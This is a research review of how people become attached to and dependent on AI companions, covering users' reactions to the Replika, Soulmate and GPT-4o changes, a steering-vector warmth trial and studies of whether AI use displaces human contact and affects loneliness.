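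The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with software. In one of the Claude study's clusters of severe attachment, users had given the AI the role of a spouse or partner, with a name and anniversaries. In over half of these cases they said outright that the relationship was real, but in many they did not. A separate cluster consisted of long stories about characters who harmed themselves or suffered abuse. Sharma and colleagues could not tell what these stories meant to most of the users who wrote them, though two briefly mentioned their own distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma.

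Removing all role-play from the analysis can also hide real attachment. A lonely teenager may find it easier to write a lonely character than to say that he is lonely. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users could feel guilt or grief over an AI companion even though they knew it was artificial. Still, counting every love scene as attachment would overestimate it. The best way for researchers to tell whether a scene reflects real attachment is to ask the user. When they can't ask, they can look for moments when the user steps out of the story, for example to say that the scene is helping them through a divorce.

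### Donors and the rest of their lives

The donated transcripts came from a survey of 303 current users of AI companions. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) therefore missed people who had tried a companion and lost interest, or who had managed to quit. Of the 303, 167 agreed to share their conversations, but 37 of these sent only screenshots, which Nguyen and colleagues did not use. Everyone in the final sample was an English-speaking adult.

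It is hard to tell which way this selection skews the results. People who are proud of their relationship with a chatbot may gladly share their transcripts, while people who are ashamed of it, or who have told the chatbot about an affair, may refuse. The 63.2% therefore applies to these donors' transcripts, not to all users of the two apps. The Claude study avoided this problem by sampling conversations at random, but it provided no way to ask users what they had meant.

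Even a complete transcript covers only part of a person's life. One woman told her chatbot she was sad to be confiding in an AI because it felt as if she had no one else, yet much of what she confided was about her boyfriend. Another, who said she would always love her chatbot, mentioned that she had good friends but didn't see how talking to them about her problems would help. These remarks are good evidence of how the women felt, but they don't show how often the women saw other people, which a measure of social integration would need.

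In the Claude study, most conversations with moderate or severe reliance suggested that the user had some human support, but with gaps. In about a quarter, that support seemed to have collapsed. The model's assessments were based only on what users happened to mention, and people who turn to a chatbot after a quarrel with their sister are more likely to mention the quarrel than the years of regular contact before it. To learn what users leave out, researchers have to ask them, as *Living with AI Companions* did by surveying Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots, which transcripts alone would not distinguish from any other gap in use.

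### Direct statements and weaker signs

Text is strong evidence of dependence when a user states it outright, in their own voice, over many sessions. If a man writes in March that he can't sleep without talking to the chatbot, mentions in May that he has tried to stop, and returns the next night to say he failed, his messages would be hard to explain any other way. Dates and details make such statements more convincing because analysts can check them against the rest of the transcript.

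A single remark is much weaker evidence of dependence. A user who tells a chatbot that she couldn't live without it, just after it has helped with her essay, may mean no more than people who say the same about their coffee machine. Self-disclosure alone is also a poor sign of dependence. Sharing private life was the most common label in Nguyen and colleagues' study, with 608 instances, but people also tell their secrets to doctors, advice columnists and strangers on trains. A man who describes his marriage in detail may need to do so to get useful advice.

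The weakest evidence is the absence of any such remark. Someone who depends on a chatbot may never say so, particularly if nobody asks.

When users do write about the bond, reading their messages can correct the impression given by counting them. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study treated a chatbot called Alaric as her partner. She told it that it had helped to keep her alive, and complained that it no longer sent her poems and flowers. She also wrote that she felt guilty for not making enough time for it. An analyst who saw only that she was using the app less might have concluded that she was losing interest.

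## What people's reactions to losing an AI reveal

People's reactions to losing a chatbot show their attachment to it more clearly than their use of it does. People may talk to a chatbot every day because of work, habit or loneliness, and these reasons should lead to different reactions when it disappears. Users rarely tell a chatbot how they would manage without it, and most have never had to find out. When a company changes or closes a service, its users find out at the same time, and some of them write about it in public.

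Separation distress is one of the four markers of attachment. According to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), attachment theory predicts that losing an attachment figure causes distress comparable to bereavement. Someone who used the chatbot only for convenience should be briefly annoyed and then switch to another product.

Dependence on an AI as a tool is hard to tell from attachment because both can make losing it distressing. A man who breaks his glasses may be helpless until he gets new ones, but any pair with the right prescription will do. An attached user would probably want that particular AI back. People can also be angry without being attached or dependent, because they paid for something they no longer get or because a company made a choice for them.

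| What the AI was to the user | Likely feeling at its loss | Likely response | Would an equally capable AI do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convenience | Annoyance | Switch to another product | Yes |
| A tool they depended on | Stress, disrupted work | Look for a replacement | Yes, once they had learned to use it |
| An attachment figure | Grief, longing | Try to get it back or recreate it | Not fully |
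| Something they had paid for or chosen | Anger | Demand a refund or protest | Only if they could choose it freely |

Real reactions usually mix several of these. A woman can mourn a chatbot, need it for her work and want her money back.

### Replika and erotic role-play

Replika used to let subscribers flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions. On 3 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play worldwide, and companions began to answer sexual messages with "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let users who had joined before February switch back.

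For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made on Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts rose from about 93 a day before the change to 374 a day after it, and a larger share of them were negative. No such increase occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the increase.

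Posts that mentioned mental health problems, with phrases such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, or from 0.10% to 3.30%. This shows that much of the reaction was what any company could expect after removing a paid feature. But there weren't necessarily five times as many people angry about money as suffering, because people can express grief in many ways and usually ask for a refund with the same word.

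Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that software had classed as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, so the software had overcounted it, but 40 linked the sadness to the loss of the user's Replika.

The people in obvious distress were a small share of the forums' members. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the Replika subreddit had 60,000 members. The 63 posts about mental health came from at most 63 people, or about 0.1% of that number. But most forum members rarely post, so we can't conclude that the other 99.9% were fine.

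The change was also an odd kind of separation. Users could still talk to their companions every day, but the companions were no longer affectionate, so the experience was closer to rejection by a partner than to a partner's absence.

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 120 Replika users to separate grief from disappointment. They asked each person to imagine that seven things had ceased to exist, including their Replika, their favourite app and a pet. Participants rated how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn, on scales up to 100. They expected to be about equally disappointed at losing Replika (74.9) and their favourite app (75.4), but to mourn Replika more than the app or any other product. Only the pet had a higher mourning rating, 74.8 compared with 64.0 for Replika.

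Asking only about disappointment would therefore not have shown what set Replika apart. But Replika's chief executive helped post the survey on the company's official forums, which probably attract its most devoted users. People may also be poor judges of how they would feel.

In an experiment with 320 users of companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues found that mourning depended on whether the companion seemed to be the same one. Users who imagined an update that left their companion unchanged had an average mourning score of 8.5, while those who imagined that it had turned cold averaged 50.6. When the company in the story offered to restore the old companion, the average fell to 39.0. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of real users soon after the 2023 change, in which those who felt that their chatbot's identity had changed also reported more mourning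 and worse mental health.

### The closure of Soulmate

Soulmate, another companion app, closed completely in September 2023. Al-Sibai reported in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users had about a week's notice. According to Scientific American, Banks saw them discussing the closure online, obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours and posted a request on their forum.

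In *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Banks analysed 58 users' answers to open-ended questions in the days before and after Soulmate closed. Most described the loss as a death, either metaphorical or literal. They knew the chatbot was not a real person, but said their feelings were real. A few were only disappointed, according to Banks's school, the Syracuse iSchool. The study is good evidence that people can grieve for a chatbot, but it can't show how many Soulmate users did, because people who didn't mind losing the app had little reason to answer.

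Most of the 58 also tried to keep their companion by saving its persona to recreate on another platform. We would expect someone who used Soulmate for convenience to switch to a rival product too, but a person who just wanted a chatbot could have started with a new character.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found similar behaviour in about 800 posts from five Reddit forums on AI companions. Many users thought of their companion as separate from the software it ran on, and some spoke of moving its "essence" to another service. Users who named the chatbot and called it "he" or "she" often wrote about heartbreak, while those who used more impersonal language tended to complain about the service. One of the latter asked whether anyone else had the same problem.

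Attachment theory would predict the link between personal language and grief, but the link is partly built into the data, because anyone who writes "I have lost my partner" is using personal language and expressing grief in the same sentence. The team also mentions over 80,000 posts about endings, but software produced that count and it is probably too high. In a test on 500 posts, the software flagged 68, and the researchers judged that 27 of those were not about endings.

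In July 2026, the Chinese chatbots Qwen and Doubao ended their companion features on the day new regulations took effect. Qwen's companions disappeared at once, while Doubao's users had three months to move their characters to a sister app. According to Sixth Tone, users suspected that the transferred characters would not be the ones they knew, which suggests that they wanted those particular characters and not just any companion.

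### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, so people could miss it for any of the reasons in the table. It was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. After protests, OpenAI brought it back as an option within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

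Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment, including one by a user who had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o as a tool, and one of these users called its removal a blow to business. About 6% expressed both. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found a similar mixture in Japanese and English comments. One person had cried all morning over the loss of a friend, while another only thought the new model's performance was uneven.

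Lai also tested whether people were angry at losing a choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to contain demands about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Some of the protest might therefore have happened even if nobody had been attached to GPT-4o.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. A language model sorted the posts and found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 of them. Each post could count towards two reasons:

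| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Benefit to society, or ethics | 25% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11% |

The relationship was the most common reason, but most of these posts didn't mention it. Only 2.3% of all intelligible posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service. That seems to favour attachment over convenience, but the hashtag asked OpenAI to keep the model, so people who had happily moved elsewhere had no reason to post under it.

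Posting peaked around the final retirement, even though users had more warning then than in August, so surprise can't have been the only cause of the protests. But by February the campaign was six months old, and users knew this time the loss was meant to be permanent.

Users might also have wanted GPT-4o back because it was better at comforting them. Many called its successors cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint, having found no earlier published study that did, and concluded that empathy had not changed. If the newer models were just as empathic, some users were probably missing a familiar manner or a particular companion rather than better support. That fits attachment, but people also dislike changes to familiar software they have no emotional bond with.

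### The Character.AI outage

An outage is a milder test because users expect the service to return. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute studied a Reddit forum of some 2.5 million members about Character.AI. Members normally wrote about 33 posts an hour, but during an outage on 10 June they wrote about 1,000 in an hour. Many posts during outages described what their writers saw as withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety and restlessness, and some people asked others for support.

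The surge is dramatic as a multiple but small as a share of the members. Even if a different person wrote each post,

1,000 / 2,500,000 = 0.0004, or 0.04%,

so at most about one member in 2,500 posted in that hour. Many of them may only have wanted to know whether the site was down for everyone, as customers do when a bank's app fails. The institute did not publish the share of posts that described withdrawal, so the size of the surge can't tell us how many people were distressed.

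The 0.04% is also not an upper limit on the share of members who were distressed. Some members may have been upset without posting, and most were probably not trying to use Character.AI at the time. If 50,000 members had tried to log on during that hour, 1,000 posts could have come from 2% of them. To find out how people felt, the institute would have needed to survey a random sample of users during the outage.

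The same caution applies to the campaign for GPT-4o. The 61,846 posts Wu analyzed came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, and the 1,482 posts Lai analyzed came from 381. Lai found that 27% of posts expressed attachment, but we can't infer that 27% of the protesters were attached, let alone 27% of GPT-4o's users.

Distress after a loss is not necessarily a sign of a disorder either. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that it may be a normal response to suddenly losing a source of support, and may also be a consumer protection issue. Some people were already anxious or lonely before the loss, so a systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, separates studies of actual interruptions from studies of what makes users vulnerable.

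### A trial with warmer and colder chatbots

In all of these cases, people chose their chatbot and chose whether to react publicly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided both kinds of self-selection in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned people to warmer or colder chatbots and asked everyone how they felt when the conversations ended.

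To vary the warmth, they used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer into a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one of these layers to push the replies in a chosen direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

*h* stands for the model's own numbers, *v* for the steering vector, and *λ* for the strength of the steering. The researchers found *v* using thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other formal and distant. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

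The researchers made five versions of the chatbot, with *λ* set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences, while the coldest was impersonal. A written instruction to be warm could have had a similar effect, but participants might have undone it by asking the chatbot to change its tone. In simulated conversations, such requests had little effect on a strongly steered model.

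The main trial began with 2,028 British adults. The UK AI Security Institute reported on the same people's emotional use of AI. Participants talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other adults had a single session with the chatbot and answered more questions about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within each one.

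The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the main trial. All ratings were out of 100.

| Rating | Warm compared with cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7 points higher on average | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher on average | Rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
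| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10 points higher on average | Fell by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |

The chatbot's appeal and people's attachment to it both peaked at *λ* = 0.5, below the warmest setting. When the researchers tested 100 other models, the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at *λ* = 0.28.

Because the versions were assigned at random, the trial is strong evidence that a warmer manner increases sadness at separation. The rise over time is harder to interpret because it came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose access for good. In earlier weeks, they would regain access on Monday. The final week was therefore the trial's best test of separation, but the increase doesn't show that attachment had grown steadily. The paid study was also ending, and 93% of participants said they had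 enjoyed it, so some may have been sad about that.

People who used a warm chatbot for four weeks showed no detectable gain in emotional or social health over those who used a cold one, based on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Right after a conversation, warm chatbots improved people's mood more than cold ones did, but that benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people in the single-session trial, so they may have missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed.

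### Wanting and liking

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking, the pleasure that something gives, and wanting, the drive to get more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split by fitting one line to each person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and another to their weekly sadness:

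| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They interpret the 23.0% whose sadness rose while their liking fell as showing signs that dependency was forming. But the main analysis considered only whether each line went up or down, so a tiny change could put someone in this group. The group was also smaller than we would expect by chance. Sadness rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two had been unrelated, about 28% (0.682 × 0.411) would have shown both. Wanting and liking therefore tended to move together.

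The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence that warmth can make sadness rise while liking falls. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one, there was one more.

Even so, the trial measured wanting only indirectly, through agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." People can feel sad when a holiday ends without planning another. People with warm chatbots also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future, which is closer to wanting but still only an intention. When Guingrich and Graziano checked people's actual use, few were still using Replika four weeks after payments stopped.

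### What a goodbye shows

Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour, since people may misreport their feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, yet 44% did it. Their average sadness score was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for the rest, so the choice was associated with reported distress.

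Politeness could explain many of the goodbyes, because people often say "please" and "thank you" to machines. The single-session trial allows a rough estimate of how many. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session, so a rate of 44% after a month (odds of 0.79) corresponds to about 28% after one session (odds of 0.39). Attachment, or anything else that developed over the month, would then explain only about 16 of the 44 percentage points.

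The results for the coldest chatbot also fit poorly with the idea that goodbyes measure attachment. People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm version, but the rate also rose at the coldest end, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Some people may have been curious whether a chatbot that had been curt for a month would say something kind. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the others.

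Attachment may still have played some part, because warmth affected the rate of goodbyes after a month but not after a single session. A choice that takes more effort than saying goodbye would better distinguish attachment from politeness. For example, most of the Soulmate users in Banks's study saved their companion's persona so that they could recreate it elsewhere, which few people would do just to be polite.

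## How AI use relates to time spent with other people

Attachment to an AI is a poor guide to how socially integrated a person is. Someone may grieve for a chatbot and still have a full social life, or may see less of their friends because of a chatbot they feel nothing for. Researchers therefore have to measure people's contact with other people to find out whether AI use adds to their ties to others, replaces them or has no effect on them.

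### Rival hypotheses

According to the displacement hypothesis, AI takes the place of other people. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Someone may ask a chatbot for help instead of a colleague, or AI may take over a task that used to involve talking to people. A man who gets a stew recipe from ChatGPT instead of ringing his mother for hers also misses whatever else they would have talked about.

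Under the compensation hypothesis, people turn to AI because they already lack company. AI use and isolation would then be correlated even if AI had no effect on anyone's relationships with other people.

AI could also help. It might finish people's work faster and free up time for friends, or let them practise a conversation that they are nervous about. The hypotheses differ most clearly in what they predict when people stop using AI:

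| Hypothesis | Link between AI use and human contact | If people stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | AI replaces exchanges with people | Contact rises |
| Compensation | Isolated people turn to AI | Contact stays the same, and loneliness may rise |
| Freed time | AI leaves more time for people | Work takes longer and contact falls |
| Practice | AI prepares people for conversations | Contact falls, perhaps only after a while |

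More than one of these explanations can be true, even of the same person. A survey taken on a single day can't distinguish displacement from compensation, because both predict that heavy users see fewer people.

Trends over time also don't establish whether AI use reduces the time people spend with each other. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer describes audio recordings of the daily lives of more than 2,000 people. She estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 every year from 2005 to 2019, a total decline of 28%. People were therefore already talking less before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

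### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who already used it. They screened 7,900 ChatGPT users in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ended up with 625 participants. All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had an account at least a month old, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and a control group of 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device. Because the control group had also agreed to give up AI, its experience was more like the other group's than if it had done nothing.

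Participants completed surveys before and during the two weeks, including short daily ones about how many people they had interacted with and how long they had socialised. The researchers then estimated

effect = change in the 14-day group − change in the one-day group.

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as better weather, cancels out. The table gives the effects in standard deviations of participants' starting scores.

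| Outcome | Effect of the 14-day break | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Number of interactions (daily surveys) | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising (daily surveys) | +0.13 | No, but the gap between the groups grew significantly |
| Time spent working (daily surveys) | −0.05 | No |

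The effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The rise in in-person interaction would move someone from the middle to about the 57th percentile. But the social support measure was the short Lubben scale, a standard measure of social integration, so the break slightly raised social integration by that measure.

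These results support displacement. They are evidence against the freed-time hypothesis, because people without AI did not work significantly longer and did not spend less time with other people.

They also show how little the topics of conversations may reveal about AI's effect on social life. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. An analyst who counted topics would have dismissed nearly all of this use as irrelevant to people's relationships. A log of the man's request for a stew recipe wouldn't show that he didn't make a phone call.

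At the end of the break, the 14-day group described in their own words how their social interactions had changed. Software classified 41.5% of the answers as describing an improvement, 42.3% as describing little or no change, and 8.8% as describing a change for the worse or a mixture. In 7.7% of answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes. In 18.8%, they described seeking more interaction in general.

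Another 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. The effect may therefore have come from less screen time rather than from losing AI in particular. Earlier experiments found that people who gave up social media also did more with others offline. No group in this trial gave up games or web search instead, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

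### Daily use and account age

Zhao and colleagues also found that the break's effect on loneliness was more beneficial for people with older ChatGPT accounts (a coefficient of −0.109). The effect didn't depend on how long people had used AI each day before the trial (0.002).

If these figures refer to a difference of one standard deviation, as is usual, they can be combined with the average effect of −0.10:

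| User | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|
| Account one standard deviation older than average | −0.10 − 0.11 = −0.21 |
| Account one standard deviation newer than average | −0.10 + 0.11 = +0.01 |
| Daily use one standard deviation above or below average | About −0.10 |

The break would then have made almost no difference to people with new accounts.

The researchers suggest that AI becomes more integrated into people's routines over the years, so giving it up would change more of their day. Someone who has asked ChatGPT about everything since 2023 may have lost the habit of asking colleagues, while a newcomer who uses it for two hours a day may still have lunch with the same people as before. If this is right, account age is a better proxy than minutes of use for the kind of integration that affects relationships with other people.

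But the researchers couldn't assign account age at random. People who joined ChatGPT early may differ from those who joined late in ways unrelated to routine. For example, early users may be more likely to work alone at a computer, in which case a reason to consult a colleague would have a larger effect on them.

The lack of an effect for daily time is also less certain than the 0.002 figure makes it look, because participants estimated their own daily use. If the real effect were −0.10, errors as large as those Parry and colleagues found in such estimates would shrink the measured effect to about −0.04, which this trial was too small to detect. People can probably remember roughly when they opened an account much better than they can estimate how many minutes a day they use it. The trial also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so it can't show whether light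 users differ from heavy ones.

### Payment, expectations and drop-out

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 participants answered another survey. The people who had gone without AI for 14 days were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Neither of these two differences had been significant when the break ended.

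They also reported using AI less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. The lasting fall in loneliness may therefore come from habits with other people that they picked up during the break. Or, after making an effort for two weeks, they may have overstated its benefits, as they may have overstated how much they had cut down on AI.

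Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or fourteen, and all the measures of loneliness and contact were self-reported, so expectations could have influenced the answers. But the break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. This makes biased answers less likely, because people who wanted to please the researchers or justify their own effort would probably have said they felt happier too. It also means that the extra company did not make participants measurably happier within a month.

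The payments may have affected the result. Participants who kept to the 14-day break earned a bonus of $80, while those in the control group earned $5.71. This probably helps explain why 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey of the break but only 74.3% of the control group did. If loneliness would have fallen by 0.3 standard deviations more among the people who left than among those who stayed, the difference in drop-out would account for about a third of the effect in a simple comparison of those who stayed (0.3 × 0.116 = 0.035). Zhao and colleagues adjusted for drop-out and got similar results, but they couldn't adjust for differences they didn't measure.

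The trial may also have understated the effect in some people. Only 81% of those who finished the 14-day break fully kept to it. The trial excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, probably including the people who depended on it most.

### A year of chatbot use

Longer studies have followed people who were free to use AI as they liked. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. At any one time, 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots for social purposes, including asking for advice on life decisions.

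The researchers examined whether loneliness at one survey predicted chatbot use at the next, four months later, and whether chatbot use predicted loneliness. The answer depended on how they measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No |

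Both measures support compensation, but only the single-question measure supports the more alarming claim that chatbots make people lonelier. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that the broader measure captures something more stable, which she would not expect a few months of chatbot use to change. That explanation is plausible, but a single question is also more vulnerable to chance, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

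People who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, which fits poorly with the compensation explanation. Participants reported how they felt rather than how often they saw others, so the study can't show whether chatbot use reduced their contact with people.

*Living with AI Companions* asked Character.AI users how much time they spent with others in person. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for their earlier companionship use. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher.

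The paper's mediation analysis puts the part of the association between chatbot use and well-being that runs through human contact at

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

It concludes that lower contact mainly explained the association, because the remaining part was not statistically significant. But that part was −0.06, more than twice as large as the part explained by lower contact. At face value, lower contact accounted for less than a third of the association. The rest may have had other causes, such as poor health or low mood.

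The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the later chatbot use, so they couldn't tell whether contact had fallen. A woman who moved to a remote village during the year and then started talking to chatbots every evening would fit their data as well as one who neglected her friends for a chatbot. Only 37% of the original 1,182 participants returned, mostly because many had left Prolific. They corrected for this statistically, but the participants who returned were more often single and had started with lower well-being.

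If AI companions do displace people, lack of time may not be the only reason. De Freitas suggests that users start to care for the AI, which can express needs and distress, and then have less care to give to others. If so, a user who feels guilty about neglecting her chatbot should be more likely to withdraw from her friends than one who uses it just as much but only for comfort. Researchers have yet to test this.

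### Relief after a conversation

Experiments lasting minutes or days have more favourable results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in different ways and asked them to rate their loneliness before and after on a scale up to 100.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Statistically significant change? |
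|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 | Yes |
| Chatting with a stranger | 38.4 | 31.3 | Yes |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | No |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | Yes |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as the stranger did. Each group had only 37 to 58 people after the researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a question about the survey, but the results held when they included those people.

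In a second experiment, 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell by about 6 points during an average session. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size in each later session. Loneliness also declined over the week, but it did so too in a control group that only answered the daily questions, so that decline can't be attributed to the chatbot. De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable.

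The relief also depended on how the chatbot talked. In another experiment, with 1,381 people, the researchers gave the same model three sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant, and it did not change significantly with a chatbot that could only do tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. The companion's advantage came largely from making people feel heard. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write reports probably gets little of this relief, although the deactivation trial suggests that such use can still displace contact with other people.

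A longer comparison with human company was less favorable to chatbots. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reproduces the abstract of an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote a short journal entry. Loneliness fell most among those who texted another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

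One reason for the difference may be that a fellow student can become a friend, invite you to a party and introduce you to others. De Freitas also has reservations about the comparison because the students who texted each other had briefly met in person first, and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

### How relief and displacement can both occur

The experiments and the year-long studies seem to contradict each other, but they compare AI with different things. A before-and-after measurement shows whether someone feels better than she did 15 minutes ago. To find out whether AI use is good for her social life, we would also need to know what she would have done instead:

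net effect = effect of the AI conversation − effect of what it replaced.

If a person would otherwise have sat alone with her thoughts, talking to a chatbot is a clear improvement. If she would have called a friend, the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that she would feel much the same in the short term, since loneliness fell by 6.7 points with the chatbot and 7.1 with a stranger. She would therefore have no reason to notice that anything was missing. But a call also keeps the friendship going and makes the friend more likely to call next time, so she could feel better after every chatbot conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the year.

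Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but are a poor substitute for a meal. The comparison illustrates the difference between short-term relief and long-term harm, though the evidence for the harm is weaker.

The studies also differ in what they measure and in whom they follow:

| Study | AI use compared with | Period | Main result |
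|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Doing nothing, videos or a stranger | 15 minutes | Less loneliness with AI than before |
| Zhao and colleagues | Going without AI | 2 weeks, with a follow-up 2 weeks later | Less loneliness and more contact without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | More or less social use, by choice | 12 months | Loneliness predicted use, and use predicted loneliness on one of two measures |
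| *Living with AI Companions* | More or less intensive use, by choice | 12 months | Heavier users spent less time with people |

Some trials, including the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, found no effect on social life, though participants in that trial who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. The trial's participants were new to Replika, and three weeks may be too short for new users to stop calling friends. That would fit the finding that the break from ChatGPT helped people with older accounts most. The trial by OpenAI and MIT and the one by Kirk and colleagues mainly compared one kind of chatbot with another, so they could have missed an effect that all chatbots share.

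The deactivation trial is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary AI use reduces human contact, because it randomly assigned who took a break from AI and measured contact directly. But it is a single trial, and the effects were small. The year-long studies are better evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots than that chatbots cause loneliness.

### People with many ties and people with few

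An average effect may also hide opposite effects on different people. *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) argues that the effects of AI companions depend on the ties a person already has. According to a summary of the argument in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), people with strong families and friendships tend to use AI alongside those relationships, for instance to rehearse a difficult talk with a partner, while isolated people are more likely to use it in place of human company. Isolated people then get less practice with others and may lose some social skill, which makes human company harder to find.

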